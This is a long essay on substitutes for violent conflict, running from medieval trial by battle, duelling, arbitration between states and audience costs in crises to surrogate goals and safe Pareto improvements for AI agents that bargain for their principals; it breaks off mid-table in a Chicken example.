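An English court that held a trial by battle also kept order during the fight and enforced the result. Leeson quotes an announcement from a later combat warning that any spectator who helped a fighter would lose his lands and goods and be imprisoned. He also quotes a royal order to a sheriff to hand over land that a claimant had won by battle. A losing champion who survived paid a £3 fine for perjury and could never again be a witness in anyone else's lawsuit.

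The judges also had a rule for draws. If the landholder's champion was still standing when the stars appeared, the landholder won. Because the judges decided whether a fight was a draw, the landholder could not gain just by disputing a loss.

*Trials by combat, tournaments, and duels* (2013), a chapter in a history of war games, reports that fights meant to replace or end hostilities mostly failed, because someone broke the terms or the fighting resumed. The lack of a judge probably explains part of this, but these combats were often between rulers or armies, who had more at stake and far more men to fight with.

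Leeson argues that trial by battle worked mostly by prompting settlements. Both sides tried to hire the best champion they could afford. Once each knew whom the other had hired, they had a fair idea of the odds and could avoid further expense by settling, even during the fight. In one twelfth-century case between a prior and a knight named Edward, the exhausted champions sat down and neither dared attack again. The parties agreed that Edward would keep the land and pay the prior 19 shillings a year. The prior would surely have asked for more had he known that the blows had blinded Edward's champion.

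The historian M. J. Russell found 598 cases from 1200 to 1250 that mention trial by battle. The parties formally pledged to fight in 226 of them, and champions fought in 123, about one in five of the total. Leeson infers that litigants settled nearly 80 per cent of the time, but acknowledges that some fights may be missing because someone died or failed to appear, or because the record was lost. Russell thought that fuller records would lower the figure to between two thirds and three quarters.

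Settlement looks less common among cases in which the parties had pledged battle, since champions fought in more than half of them (123 of 226). But 82 of the fights were in criminal cases and only 38 in civil ones, and nobody has published the same breakdown for the pledges, so the share of pledged land disputes that ended in a fight is unknown. The figures also come from after 1179, when Henry II allowed the holder of disputed land to choose a jury instead. Those who still chose battle may have been unusually confident, or unusually afraid of what their neighbours would say on a jury.

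The medievalist Jonathan Jarrett, in History News Network's *Just one long ordeal?* (2010), disputes Leeson's similar argument about ordeals, such as plunging a hand into boiling water. Jarrett thinks medieval judges often aimed at peace more than at the right answer. A court too weak to enforce its verdict could not expect obedience from a party who had already ignored the community's rules, so it pushed for a compromise both sides could accept. He cites Stephen White's work on western France, where people often proposed ordeals only to delay a case and avoided most of them.

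If Jarrett's point also holds for trial by battle, frequent settlement may reflect weak courts rather than efficient bargaining. That seems more plausible for eleventh-century France than for thirteenth-century England, where the king could send a sheriff. Both explanations predict few fights, so Russell's figures fit both. Elema (2012) finds in *Trial by Battle in France and England* that battles, whether threatened or fought, were above all about status and reputation, which is another reason to doubt a purely economic account.

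The loser in a dispute over the manor of Lesnes, in Kent, had already shown that he would take up arms. Voth and Cassidy's *Rose of Dover, Richard of Chilham and the duel for a manor* traces the claim of Richard of Chilham, an illegitimate half-brother of King Henry III, and his wife Rose. One of their opponents was Robert fitz Walter, who had led the barons' rebellion against King John in 1215. The dispute went through the courts for eight years. After a duel in 1227, fitz Walter formally gave up his claim to 144 acres, and in 1240 Richard and Rose were able to lease out the manor for 1,000 marks.

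A baron with fitz Walter's lands could bear the loss of one manor and had little reason to start another rebellion over it. But the king was hardly a neutral enforcer, because he had lent Richard £40 to pay for the duel. The loan also complicates Leeson's view that battle tended to give land to whoever valued it most. Richard was often in debt, and Voth and Cassidy suggest that his opponents may have chosen battle hoping he could not afford it.

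### Monkeys without their police

The human cases cannot isolate the effect of an enforcer, because societies with strong courts differ from others in many ways. Jessica Flack and colleagues studied 84 captive pigtailed macaques, among whom a few powerful males did most of the policing, which means stepping into a fight between others and stopping it without taking sides. The researchers removed these males for short periods, left the rest of the group as it was, and compared the behaviour of the others with and without them.

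According to the summary in *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks*, the remaining monkeys bit each other more often and their aggression became more intense. Flack and colleagues also found that friendly contact and reconciliation after fights became less common. The males had therefore affected more than the fights they broke up, perhaps because the other monkeys felt safer approaching one another when these males were present.

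This is good evidence that removing an enforcer can make conflict worse, but it comes from one captive group. The males were also among its most powerful members, so some of the extra fighting may have been about rank while they were gone. They also did not enforce the result of any contest. Their policing only made it hard for anyone to keep fighting. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* distinguishes policing from punishment, in which a third party attacks the wrongdoer.

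*Measuring dominance certainty and assessing its impact on individual and societal health* explains that monkeys police only when the risk of retaliation is low, which happens when many group members regularly signal that they accept the policing animal's power. Flack and the primatologist Frans de Waal expected rhesus macaques to do little policing, because they thought power in that species was spread too evenly. *Policing in Nonhuman Primates* found that high-ranking rhesus macaques do police, partly by supporting one side, and that more policing went with less conflict in the group. That link is only a correlation, and a group that is already calm may be easier to police.

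### Arbitration between states

No outsider has that kind of power over large states, yet states have often obeyed rulings that nobody could enforce. The most famous case began with the *Alabama*, a warship that a British shipyard built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. It captured or destroyed more than sixty Northern merchant ships. The United States held Britain responsible, and some American politicians wanted Canada as compensation.

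In the 1871 Treaty of Washington, the United States and Britain agreed to arbitration and set out the neutral duties by which the arbitrators would judge Britain. Each appointed one arbitrator, as did Italy, Switzerland and Brazil. The arbitrators first ruled out the potentially enormous American claim for the cost of a longer war, and in September 1872 they awarded the United States $15.5 million. The British arbitrator refused to sign, but Britain paid the following year.

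Britain had good reasons to pay even though nobody would have punished a refusal. The sum was small for the richest country in the world. Britain also had the largest merchant fleet, so in a later war it would want neutral countries, including the United States, to stop their shipyards from building raiders for its enemies. The award confirmed that neutral countries had to do this. That rule was worth more to Britain than the money, so the honouring condition was met.

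States have a mixed but fairly good record of complying with judgments of the International Court of Justice, which has heard disputes between states since 1946. In a 2004 article, Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams put compliance at roughly two thirds. Constanze Schulte, in a book published the same year, took a more favourable view and found few cases of open defiance. Estimates of compliance depend heavily on how one counts states that comply late or only in part. The United Nations Security Council may enforce the court's judgments, but has never done so.

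Sara McLaughlin Mitchell and Paul Hensel (2007) studied agreements between states over territory, rivers and maritime zones. They found that states were more likely to carry out a settlement reached through binding arbitration or a court than one reached through bilateral talks or non-binding help from a third party. No police force enforces binding rulings, so this advantage must come from something else, such as a clearer record of who owes what or the damage to a state's reputation if it refuses to comply.

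Todd Allee and Paul Huth (2006) suggest that leaders also want rulings as political cover. A president who loses territory in court can blame the judges instead of having to defend his own decision to give it away. In data on territorial disputes from 1919 to 1995, Allee and Huth found that governments were more likely to choose a legal ruling over bilateral talks when they faced strong domestic opposition or when the public cared a great deal about the territory. This is evidence about why leaders go to court. It does not directly show that blaming the judges works after a loss, though leaders would presumably stop doing it if it never worked.

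An excuse to back down is of little use to a leader who would rather fight. In 1977 an arbitration tribunal awarded three islands near the Beagle Channel, at the tip of South America, to Chile. Argentina's military government declared the award void and came close to invading in December 1978. Both governments then accepted mediation by the Pope. A 1984 treaty left the islands with Chile but gave Argentina most of the disputed waters, and Argentine voters approved it in a referendum. The Pope had no more power to punish than the tribunal did, but he could propose a compromise, and a Catholic country can give way to the Pope more easily than to Chile. By then Argentina had also lost the Falklands War and replaced its military rulers with an elected government, so mediation was only part of the reason for the settlement.

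### Losers who can stop the process

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for supporting the contras, a rebel army, and for mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States stopped taking part after the court decided it could hear the case. In 1986 the court found that the United States had broken international law and owed reparations. The ruling was clear, but only the Security Council could enforce it, and the United States used its veto there to block a resolution calling on it to comply. Congress also approved another $100 million for the contras. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted good relations with Washington, dropped the claim.

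In the World Trade Organization (WTO), as in medieval Iceland, the winner of a dispute has to enforce the result. A panel decides whether a country has broken trade rules. If the country refuses to change its policy, the WTO can authorise the winner to impose tariffs on it up to a certain value. This helps a large economy more than a small one, whose tariffs the loser may hardly notice.

Until 2019 the loser could appeal to a standing Appellate Body, which needed three members to hear a case. The United States complained that the body had exceeded its powers and blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the body was left with too few members to hear cases. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, and because nobody can hear the appeal, the ruling never becomes final. WTO members call this an "appeal into the void". The WTO never had a police force to enforce its rulings,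 and now the loser can also prevent an official declaration that it lost.

The United States again blocked the selection of new Appellate Body members on 25 September 2026, according to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026). *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) quotes the head of the WTO's legal division as counting 25 appeals into the void, apparently since 2019, with four in the past year.

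As a substitute, some members have promised one another to send appeals to arbitrators instead of the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that 61 of the 166 members take part and that the arrangement has resolved two appeals. It also reports that, across the WTO over two years, members brought 22 new disputes, let five panel reports take effect without an appeal, and settled or otherwise resolved another eight disputes themselves. Members had brought 39 disputes in 2018 alone, but that year was unusual because new American tariffs on steel and aluminium prompted many complaints.

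### Whether enforcement is necessary

The payment for the *Alabama* refutes the claim that losers never comply without an enforcer. A weaker claim, that losers comply without an enforcer only when they have little reason to fight, is much harder to reject. High compliance rates do not refute it, because states mostly choose which disputes to submit and may go to court only when both sides could accept losing. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a similar doubt about compliance with treaties in 1996.

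Cases in which a state did not want to be in court are more informative, and the court's record is worse in these than in cases that both sides agreed to bring. Iceland refused to take part when Britain and West Germany sued it over fishing limits in the 1970s, and did not accept the judgments. Iran ignored a 1980 order to release the American diplomats it was holding hostage. Both states had refused the procedure from the start, so their later defiance is not surprising, but it suggests that the court's good record in other cases is partly due to the parties' willingness to accept a result before they heard it.

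Selection can also work in the other direction. Governments often go to court because talks have failed, so judges may receive harder disputes than negotiators do, and Mitchell and Hensel's comparison may understate what binding rulings achieve. Allee and Huth's results fit this possibility, since the governments in their data turned to courts when concessions were politically difficult.

Libya and Chad are a rare case in which the parties had already fought over the same stake, in their case for years. It was the Aouzou Strip, a stretch of border desert that Libya had occupied since 1973. In February 1994 the International Court of Justice awarded all of it to Chad, and Libya withdrew its troops by the end of May under United Nations observation. Nobody had threatened to drive Libya out, but Chad's army had beaten it badly in 1987, and it was under international sanctions over the bombing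 of an airliner. So it had reason to doubt that another war would go well, and the ruling let it leave without surrendering to Chad.

The WTO offers a different kind of test because, since 2019, members that lose a dispute have been able to block the ruling without leaving the organisation or openly breaking its rules. Many have still let rulings stand. Some probably cared little about the case or had promised not to block rulings this way. Others may expect to win a later dispute and want the loser to accept that ruling too.

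## Reputation and audiences

A country that accepts a trade ruling it could have blocked gains a reputation abroad for following the rules, but its own steelworkers may see only a government that gave in to foreigners.

Any loser can face both sorts of onlooker. In the honouring condition, R stands for the standing he loses if others see him break the agreement. But some audiences care more about toughness and think less of him for accepting defeat. If T is their penalty for giving way, the condition becomes

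**L − T + q(F + S + R) ≥ pV − c + g**

In the running example, rejecting a lost coin toss was worth 30 and L was zero. If everyone would recognise a breach, R is 35 and there are no other penalties, the loser accepts the result because 35 is more than 30. If his friends would also despise him for giving way, and T is 10, the left-hand side falls to 25, which is less than 30, so he fights.

Admiration for toughness can also support a substitute if onlookers accept the substitute as a way to prove toughness. Onlookers then penalise a man who refuses to take part, while one who takes part and loses keeps his good name. The duel of honour worked this way for about four centuries.

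### Challenge, seconds and code

A duel began when one man felt insulted and demanded an apology or a fight, usually in a letter delivered by a friend, known as his second. The other man chose a second too. The seconds were supposed to look for a settlement first. If they failed, they arranged the place, weapons and distance, and watched the fight. Hassani-Mahmooei and Vahabi (2013), in *Identity, Authority and Evolution of Order*, mention one code of 26 rules, adopted at Clonmel in Ireland in 1777.

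In a pistol duel, the two men could usually satisfy honour by exchanging shots, whether or not anyone was hit. They were defending their reputations, and both could keep them, whereas two men disputing a piece of land cannot both have it. A duellist who came off worse therefore had little reason to reject the result.

In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, challenged the Earl of Winchilsea to a duel for accusing him of disgraceful motives. According to The Victorian Web, Winchilsea fired into the air and afterwards added the word "apology" to a conciliatory public letter. Wellington then resumed his duties as prime minister.

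In a Commons debate on 11 March 1844, recorded in Hansard, Captain Bernal described how officers had been punished for not fighting duels. He said a court-martial had tried a lieutenant colonel of marines in 1818 for neglecting to demand satisfaction. More recently, an ensign in Bombay had lost his rank and pay for six months because he had taken a blow without seeking redress. Bernal also admitted that he had helped to drive an officer out of his regiment for refusing a duel.

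Military law already allowed a court-martial to dismiss an officer for sending a challenge, but Bernal called that clause a dead letter. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer valued his career at 100. If the army dismissed one duellist in fifty and fellow officers forced out nine in ten of those who refused to fight, the expected penalty was 2 for fighting and 90 for refusing. A man could dislike duelling, believe that most of his colleagues disliked it too, and still fight because he expected them to enforce the custom.

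### What onlookers learned from a duel

Allen and Reed explain the duel as a screen, a test that sorts people by something onlookers can't see directly. When ministers and great landowners filled government posts by personal recommendation, they needed people they could trust. They couldn't easily see how much a man had invested in his "social capital", the connections and obligations that made him trustworthy. But a man who had invested heavily had more to lose if polite society expelled him, so he would run a greater risk to stay in it.

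Suppose, for illustration, that membership of the ruling circle is worth 100 to a man who has made this investment and 20 to one who has not. If the danger of a duel amounts to an expected loss between those values, say 40, only the first man will fight, and onlookers can tell the two apart. At 10 both would fight, and at 120 neither would, so onlookers would learn nothing.

This account explains several odd features of duels. A trivial insult could lead to a duel because the quarrel was only an occasion for the test. The rules excluded people of low rank because they were not candidates for the posts in question. Skill should have mattered little, since the purpose was to see who would turn up. British practice fits this, as duellists there had largely given up swords for pistols by the late eighteenth century. French practice fits less well, since Hassani-Mahmooei and Vahabi report that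 89 per cent of French duellists in the 1880s used the épée, a light sword that rewards training.

The account also predicts that duelling fades when governments stop relying on patronage. In Britain the two changes came close together, but duelling declined first. Duels had almost disappeared by the early 1850s, while open competitive examinations became the normal way into the civil service only in 1870. Prussia is harder to explain, because it examined candidates for senior posts from the late eighteenth century, yet German duelling flourished until the end of the nineteenth. Allen and Reed's explanation may still hold for Britain if patronage was already losing importance before examinations replaced it, but it doesn't seem to work as a general rule.

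A rival explanation is that men fought to protect their access to credit. Where courts were slow and lenders relied on a borrower's word, a man who left an accusation of lying unanswered could lose his loans as well as his friends. The threat of a challenge would also have made people more careful about accusing each other. Kingston notes in *The deadliest of games* that duelling faded in the northern United States in the early nineteenth century while it grew in the South. That would fit the credit explanation if Southern planters depended more on personal loans, though the two regions differed in many other ways.

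The two explanations differ on which insults should lead to a duel. If duels protected credit, most should have followed accusations that made a man look dishonest or unreliable. If they served as a screen, almost any slight would have been enough. But the insult is often hard to establish. In July 1843 Lieutenant Munro killed his brother-in-law, Lieutenant Colonel Fawcett, in a duel. The Secretary at War, Sir Henry Hardinge, believed that Fawcett had merely told Munro to leave a room, but Munro's supporters in Parliament said that Fawcett had used much stronger language.

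### Britain turns against the duellists

In 1840 the Earl of Cardigan, a cavalry commander, shot and wounded Captain Harvey Tuckett in a duel on Wimbledon Common. The House of Lords tried Cardigan and acquitted him. Oman explains that the charge named the victim as Harvey Tuckett, and the prosecution had not proved that this was the same man as the James Garnett Harvey Tuckett whom Cardigan shot. The peers were evidently still willing to protect a duellist. But when Cardigan went to a play in Drury Lane the day he was acquitted, the audience yelled and hissed until the performance stopped, and he had to leave by a side door (Landale 2010). Newspapers also mocked men who duelled with paper bullets or with pistols loaded only with powder.

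Opinion of duelling was changing among the people whose approval officers wanted. Landale adds that an Anti-Duelling Association founded in 1843 had 326 members, many of them officers, noblemen or members of Parliament. Officers could easily ignore ridicule from radicals, but it was harder to call a man a coward for refusing to duel when admirals and generals had publicly taken his side.

Munro risked the old penalty if he refused to duel and the new one if he fought. In a letter read to the Commons, he said that he had consulted six people before the duel, including a general, and that all of them thought he had to fight unless Fawcett apologised. Munro was a fugitive from a homicide charge when he wrote this, so he had good reason to blame his advisers, but his account fits what Bernal said about the army. After the duel Munro fled abroad and lost his commission, and the government refused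 a pension to Fawcett's widow. Hansard records that on 27 February 1844 Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, cited the lost commission and the refused pension in the Commons as proof that the government was discouraging duels. He also declined to propose a new law, because he thought the custom was already dying out.

Two weeks later Hardinge, who had been Wellington's second in a duel fifteen years earlier, announced new Articles of War, the rules that governed soldiers. Under the new articles, an officer could be dismissed for giving or accepting a challenge, or for reproaching another officer who refused one. The Queen declared that officers who refused challenges and were willing to apologise or accept an apology had behaved honourably. Officers who declined to fight, and their friends, could now point to this public statement.

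The articles covered only quarrels between officers on full pay, and Hardinge said that an officer insulted by a civilian should remain free to defend his honour. Thomas Duncombe, another MP, doubted that the articles would work at all. He told the House that hardly a man listening would have acted differently after an insult like the one Munro had received.

Duels nevertheless became very rare. Two French exiles fought the last recorded duel in England in October 1852. Peel's remarks suggest that the rules followed a change in opinion more than they caused it, though the rules probably made it easier for the remaining reluctant officers to refuse a challenge.

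*Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman* (2017) warns against treating this as a complete change of heart. In 1862 Captain Robertson of the 4th Dragoon Guards faced a court-martial after a man called him a blackguard at his club and threatened to horsewhip him. Robertson had not challenged the man to a duel, and his fellow officers had tried to force him out of the regiment. The court acquitted him, but the officers had still been enforcing the old penalty eighteen years after the new articles. Some newspapers sympathised with both sides. They complained that gentlemen had lost one way to answer an insult and had no adequate replacement, since a libel case would only spread the insult further.

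The article also records a less flattering nineteenth-century explanation, that aristocrats gave up duelling when shop assistants took it up. This is close to what Allen and Reed's theory predicts, because a test that anyone can pass no longer distinguishes an elite. Hassani-Mahmooei and Vahabi put more weight on the state. In their computer simulation, each man ignores an insult, goes to court or fights, depending on his skill, his peers' reactions and official punishment. They report that the simulation reproduces the different histories of duelling in England, France and Germany. Many combinations of causes might produce the same histories, so the match is weak evidence for any one combination.

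When duelling ended in Britain, the brawls and ambushes it had replaced did not return. By then gentlemen had courts, police and newspapers, and most could keep their standing without fighting. A substitute can therefore disappear because people no longer need it, unlike the one that collapsed at Thyrea.

### Honour for touching an enemy

Plains warriors could win some of their people's highest honours by counting coup, which meant touching an enemy with a hand, a bow or a special stick and need not hurt anyone. The naturalist George Bird Grinnell, who knew the Cheyenne well, wrote in 1910 that they thought it bravest of all to touch an unhurt enemy and leave him alive. Shooting a man from a distance earned less honour because it took less courage. Warriors recited their coups in public, where companions who had been at the fight could contradict a false claim.

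The touch was valuable because it endangered the warrior. Nobody admired a man for touching someone who could not fight back, so the practice could spare the enemy only by exposing the warrior to greater risk. Duellists who fired into the air likewise spared their opponents at greater risk to themselves.

War on the Plains remained deadly even though warriors were admired for counting coup. A warrior could also count coup on an enemy whom someone else had just killed or wounded, so the honour did not depend on sparing the enemy. Groups fought for horses and hunting grounds as well as honour, and in 1873 a Lakota force killed at least seventy Pawnee, many of them women and children, at what is now called Massacre Canyon in Nebraska. The custom sometimes gave individual warriors a reason to spare an enemy, but a group that wanted to drive its rivals off the land had no reason to stop at touching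 them.

Warriors could still earn the honour against a completely different enemy. In 1945 Joe Medicine Crow, a Crow soldier in the American army, knocked the rifle from a German soldier's hands and began to choke him, but spared him when the man called out for his mother. Crow elders later accepted this as one of the four deeds that traditionally made a man a war chief. The German army knew nothing of the custom, but the elders' judgment mattered to Medicine Crow because the audience he cared about was his own people.

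### The price of an empty threat

Leaders of states also have audiences at home. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled an international crisis as a contest between two leaders who can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, a penalty from onlookers at home that grows as the public confrontation goes on.

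Fearon concluded that the leader with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and he expected democracies to have this advantage. In an invented example, war would leave each leader 20 points worse off than giving way quietly at the start. Leader A's audience cost rises by 5 points a day and leader B's by 2. After four days, A would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, and from then on A prefers to fight. B would lose only 8 points by backing down at that point, so B should give way if it understands A's position. But if the crisis continues past the tenth day, both leaders prefer war to backing down, although both would have preferred a quiet concession at the start.

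Public promises can help or harm a substitute for fighting. A president who publicly swears to accept an arbitrator's award raises R, because voters may punish him for breaking his word. If he swears never to surrender any territory, he raises T and makes it harder to accept an award that goes against him.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) reports an experiment in which more than 1,100 American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to push out the invaders and then did nothing. The invader won in both versions. In the first, 33 per cent of respondents disapproved of how the president had handled the situation, and in the second, 49 per cent did, so the empty threat added 16 percentage points of disapproval. Tomz also found that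 the added disapproval was greater the further the president escalated before backing down.

A penalty of this size does not by itself make a threat credible, because fighting may be even less popular. A president who expects to lose 16 points by backing down and 25 by fighting still has a political reason to back down. Trager (2024) makes this objection in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* and describes two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

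The comparison also changes two things at once, since the president who bluffed both threatened war and broke his word, while the one who stayed out did neither. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the penalty for inconsistency from the penalty for belligerence, meaning disapproval of the threat itself. Suppose a third president makes the threat and carries it out, and disapproval is 33 per cent for staying out, 40 per cent for threatening and fighting, and 49 per cent for threatening and backing down. Only 9 points of the 16-point gap between staying out and backing down would be due to inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. Hawkish respondents mainly punished inconsistency and dovish ones mainly punished belligerence, so how much an empty threat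 hurts a leader depends on whose support the leader needs.

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders rarely committed themselves clearly enough for the public to catch them in a bluff. They warned of grave consequences but left the time, place and response open. Voters seemed to care more about whether a policy was sensible than whether it matched an earlier speech. No public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat in any of the cases.

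Snyder and Borghard acknowledge a difficulty with this evidence. If leaders expect to be punished severely for empty threats, they will avoid making them, and historians will see few leaders punished. Still, their reading of individual crises suggests that leaders avoided reckless bluffs mainly because such bluffs were bad policy. Audience costs appear to exist, but are probably smaller and easier to escape than Fearon's model assumes.

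Snyder and Borghard mention that a leader can get out of a threat by claiming that a minor action, such as boycotting the opponent's Olympic Games, has fulfilled it. Limited military retaliation is a more dangerous way to do the same thing.

### Iran's missiles in 2020 and 2025

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful commanders, near Baghdad airport. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, promised severe revenge. President Trump warned that the United States had chosen 52 Iranian sites to hit if Iran struck any Americans or American assets.

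On 8 January Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, most of them at Al Asad. The Iraqi government said Iran had notified it as the attack was beginning, and American commanders had already moved many people out of danger. The missiles killed nobody at the bases, though the Pentagon later diagnosed more than a hundred soldiers with traumatic brain injuries. Iranian state television claimed at least 80 Americans had died. Khamenei called the attack a slap in the face for the United States, while Iran's foreign minister said his country had completed a proportionate response and did not want war. Trump told Americans that all was well, played down the injuries, and announced sanctions instead of bombing the 52 sites. His approval rating did not fall, which fits Snyder and Borghard's finding better than Fearon's model.

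Each government could present the result at home as a success. Potter and Baum's *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (2010) argues that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public can't reliably find out whether a leader's policy worked. Iran's control of television made it easier to present missiles that had killed nobody as a heavy blow. The Revolutionary Guards, whose support Khamenei needed, presumably knew the blow wasn't heavy, but they had taken part in the decision.

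The restraint did not prevent deaths. A few hours after the missile attack, Iranian air defence crews, on alert for an American response, shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. In March, rockets killed two American soldiers and a British one at another Iraqi base, and the United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia. For the time being, neither government resumed open attacks on the other's territory or bases, but the conflict continued through allies.

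In June 2025, during a war between Israel and Iran, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The next day, 23 June, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. Iran's security council said that Iran had fired as many missiles as the Americans had used bombs, and that the attack posed no danger to Qatar. Iranian state media called the attack a powerful victory. Trump called it very weak, said that defenders had shot down 13 of the missiles, and thanked Iran for the early notice. Nobody was hurt, although one missile damaged communications equipment. Within hours, Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran.

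Iran helped make the limit clear by firing a matching number of missiles. If it had fired fifty, American commanders might have wondered whether more would follow, but an equal number suggested that Iran considered the matter settled. The United States also had to cooperate. Trump thanked Iran and did not retaliate, which let Khamenei tell his supporters that Iran had struck last.

The exchange ended that round of fighting but did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign against Iran and killed Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states, killing American soldiers. The main fighting lasted until a ceasefire in April.

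The attack on Al Udeid therefore helped keep the United States and Iran from open war for at most about eight months. It may have made the later war more likely, if American and Israeli leaders concluded from Iran's mild response that it could not or would not do much damage. This is a guess, and it is weakened by the other evidence they had about Iran's strength, including the damage Israel had done to its air defences in 2025. A limited strike has to look strong to supporters at home and mild to the opponent, and an opponent that sees only mildness may decide that it can attack again without suffering much harm.

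## How surrogate goals, token games and simulated conflict work

In June 2025 Iran chose a mild attack and relied on the United States to interpret it correctly. A surrogate goal leaves less to the attacker's judgment, because the party that expects threats arranges in advance for a harmless threat to work as well as a harmful one. Token games and simulated conflict also replace a harmful act with a less harmful one, but they depend on the parties keeping their promises.

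### What Alice and Bob each expect

Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements that would do Bob $1,000 of damage unless he leaves the market. In this invented example, his leaving is worth $300 to her, and the market is worth $500 to him. His agent gives in to 40 per cent of such threats, and Alice always carries out a threat that fails. On average, each threat brings her $120 from concessions and costs her $60 in advertisements, a net gain of $60. Bob loses an average of $200 from concessions and $600 from advertisements.

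Now Alice threatens to burn the $100 instead. If the agent still gives in 40 per cent of the time, her net gain is $60 as before, but Bob's average loss falls from $800 to $200.

For this to work, burning the money has to cost Alice as much as the advertisements would and do Bob no harm, and the threat of it has to persuade the agent just as often. The last condition must hold almost exactly. If the agent gave in to 39 per cent of threats to burn money, they would be worth $56 to Alice and she would go back to advertisements. If it gave in to 50 per cent, they would be worth $100, and Bob could expect to receive more threats.

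### Concession equivalence

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could make the agent less likely to give in to default threats, so that Alice has a reason to prefer the harmless threat. But if Alice ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps because she doesn't understand it, the agent will give in too rarely to threats that really hurt Bob.

He could instead make the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for her. DiGiovanni describes this with a cost ratio, α. An agent's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. If α is 1.01, the agent responds to the burning of $100 as it would to $101 of advertisements. Alice has the same chance of success for a dollar less, so she prefers to burn money. Her demands might rise very slightly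 because her threats have become cheaper, but otherwise she has no reason to change them.

A larger α can make up for her doubts about the agent. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it would ignore a threat to burn money. Such a threat then works 36 per cent of the time, and a threat to burn $100 is worth only $44 to her. She would switch if burning $75 had the same effect on the agent as $100 of advertisements, which makes α about 1.33.

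DiGiovanni also points out that concession equivalence doesn't require a broad change of values. The agent could treat burning money as serious only when someone uses it as a threat. In the strict sense, an agent has a surrogate goal only if it dislikes the burning for its own sake.

### Baumann's two obstacles

Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, describes two reasons why a threatener might still aim at what the principal really cares about.

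One is private information. Suppose Alice's cousin runs a newspaper and sells her $100 of advertisements for $50, and Bob doesn't know this. Threatening advertisements is now worth $90 to her, while threatening to burn $100 is still worth $60. To get her to threaten burning instead, Bob's agent would have to respond to the burning of $50 as it would to $100 of advertisements, an α of 2. But Bob can't tell who gets such a discount, so he has to offer everyone the same terms. A rival for whom Bob's departure is worth only $120 would lose $12 on average by threatening to spend or burn $100, so would not threaten Bob. If burning $50 has the same effect, the rival gains $18 on average by threatening it. Increasing Bob's protection against threateners with hidden advantages therefore encourages threats from people who would not otherwise have made them.

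The other obstacle is that people infer what someone cares about largely from what they do. A man who looks both ways before he crosses the road evidently wants to stay alive. A well-designed surrogate goal doesn't show in an agent's behavior this way, because Bob doesn't want the agent to spend his money on stopping strangers from burning theirs. So Alice sees plenty of evidence that the agent cares about Bob's business, but none that it cares whether anyone burns banknotes. The agent could spend a little on the surrogate goal to prove its sincerity, but this wastes resources. Baumann prefers AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

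### What makes an improvement safe

Alice and Bob could in principle skip the threats and agree on a price. But each may expect to do well without a deal, or claim to in order to get a better one. An SPI avoids this dispute because it leaves both sides at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever that outcome would have been.

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine principals who send delegates to play a game and have no idea how they will play it, not even the odds. To show that a change helps everyone, they need some link between play in the original game and play in the changed one. They assume two, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, also adopt:

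- Delegates never choose a dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some particular alternative whatever the other side does. Deleting it from the game doesn't change how they play.
- Delegates play games of identical structure alike. Two games have identical structure if their actions match one to one and each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of those in the other, plus a constant.

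The second assumption is that rescaling the payoffs doesn't change how the game is played, just as converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is. A program that maximises its expected payoff will make the same choices after the rescaling. The assumption is less secure for people, who may play differently just because the numbers look less frightening.

### Chicken with Concede

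Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add a third option, Concede, for Player 2 only. If he concedes, he gets 0 and Player 1 gets 8, whatever Player 1 does. Swerving always gives him more, either 1 or 3, so Concede is a dominated action and he would never choose it in the original game.

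The two players' payoffs add up to at most 8 in any outcome. If each player expects the other to swerve, and so expects 5, no fixed division can give both what they expect.

A token game can still help them. Each player writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words have no effect in themselves, but the players have promised to act in the real game based on what they wrote.

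| Announcements by Players 1 and 2 | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What they have promised to do | Who could gain by breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays him 3 | Player 1, by keeping the 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The same, with a payment of 5 | Player 1, by keeping the 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The same, with a payment of 4 | Player 1, by keeping the 4 |
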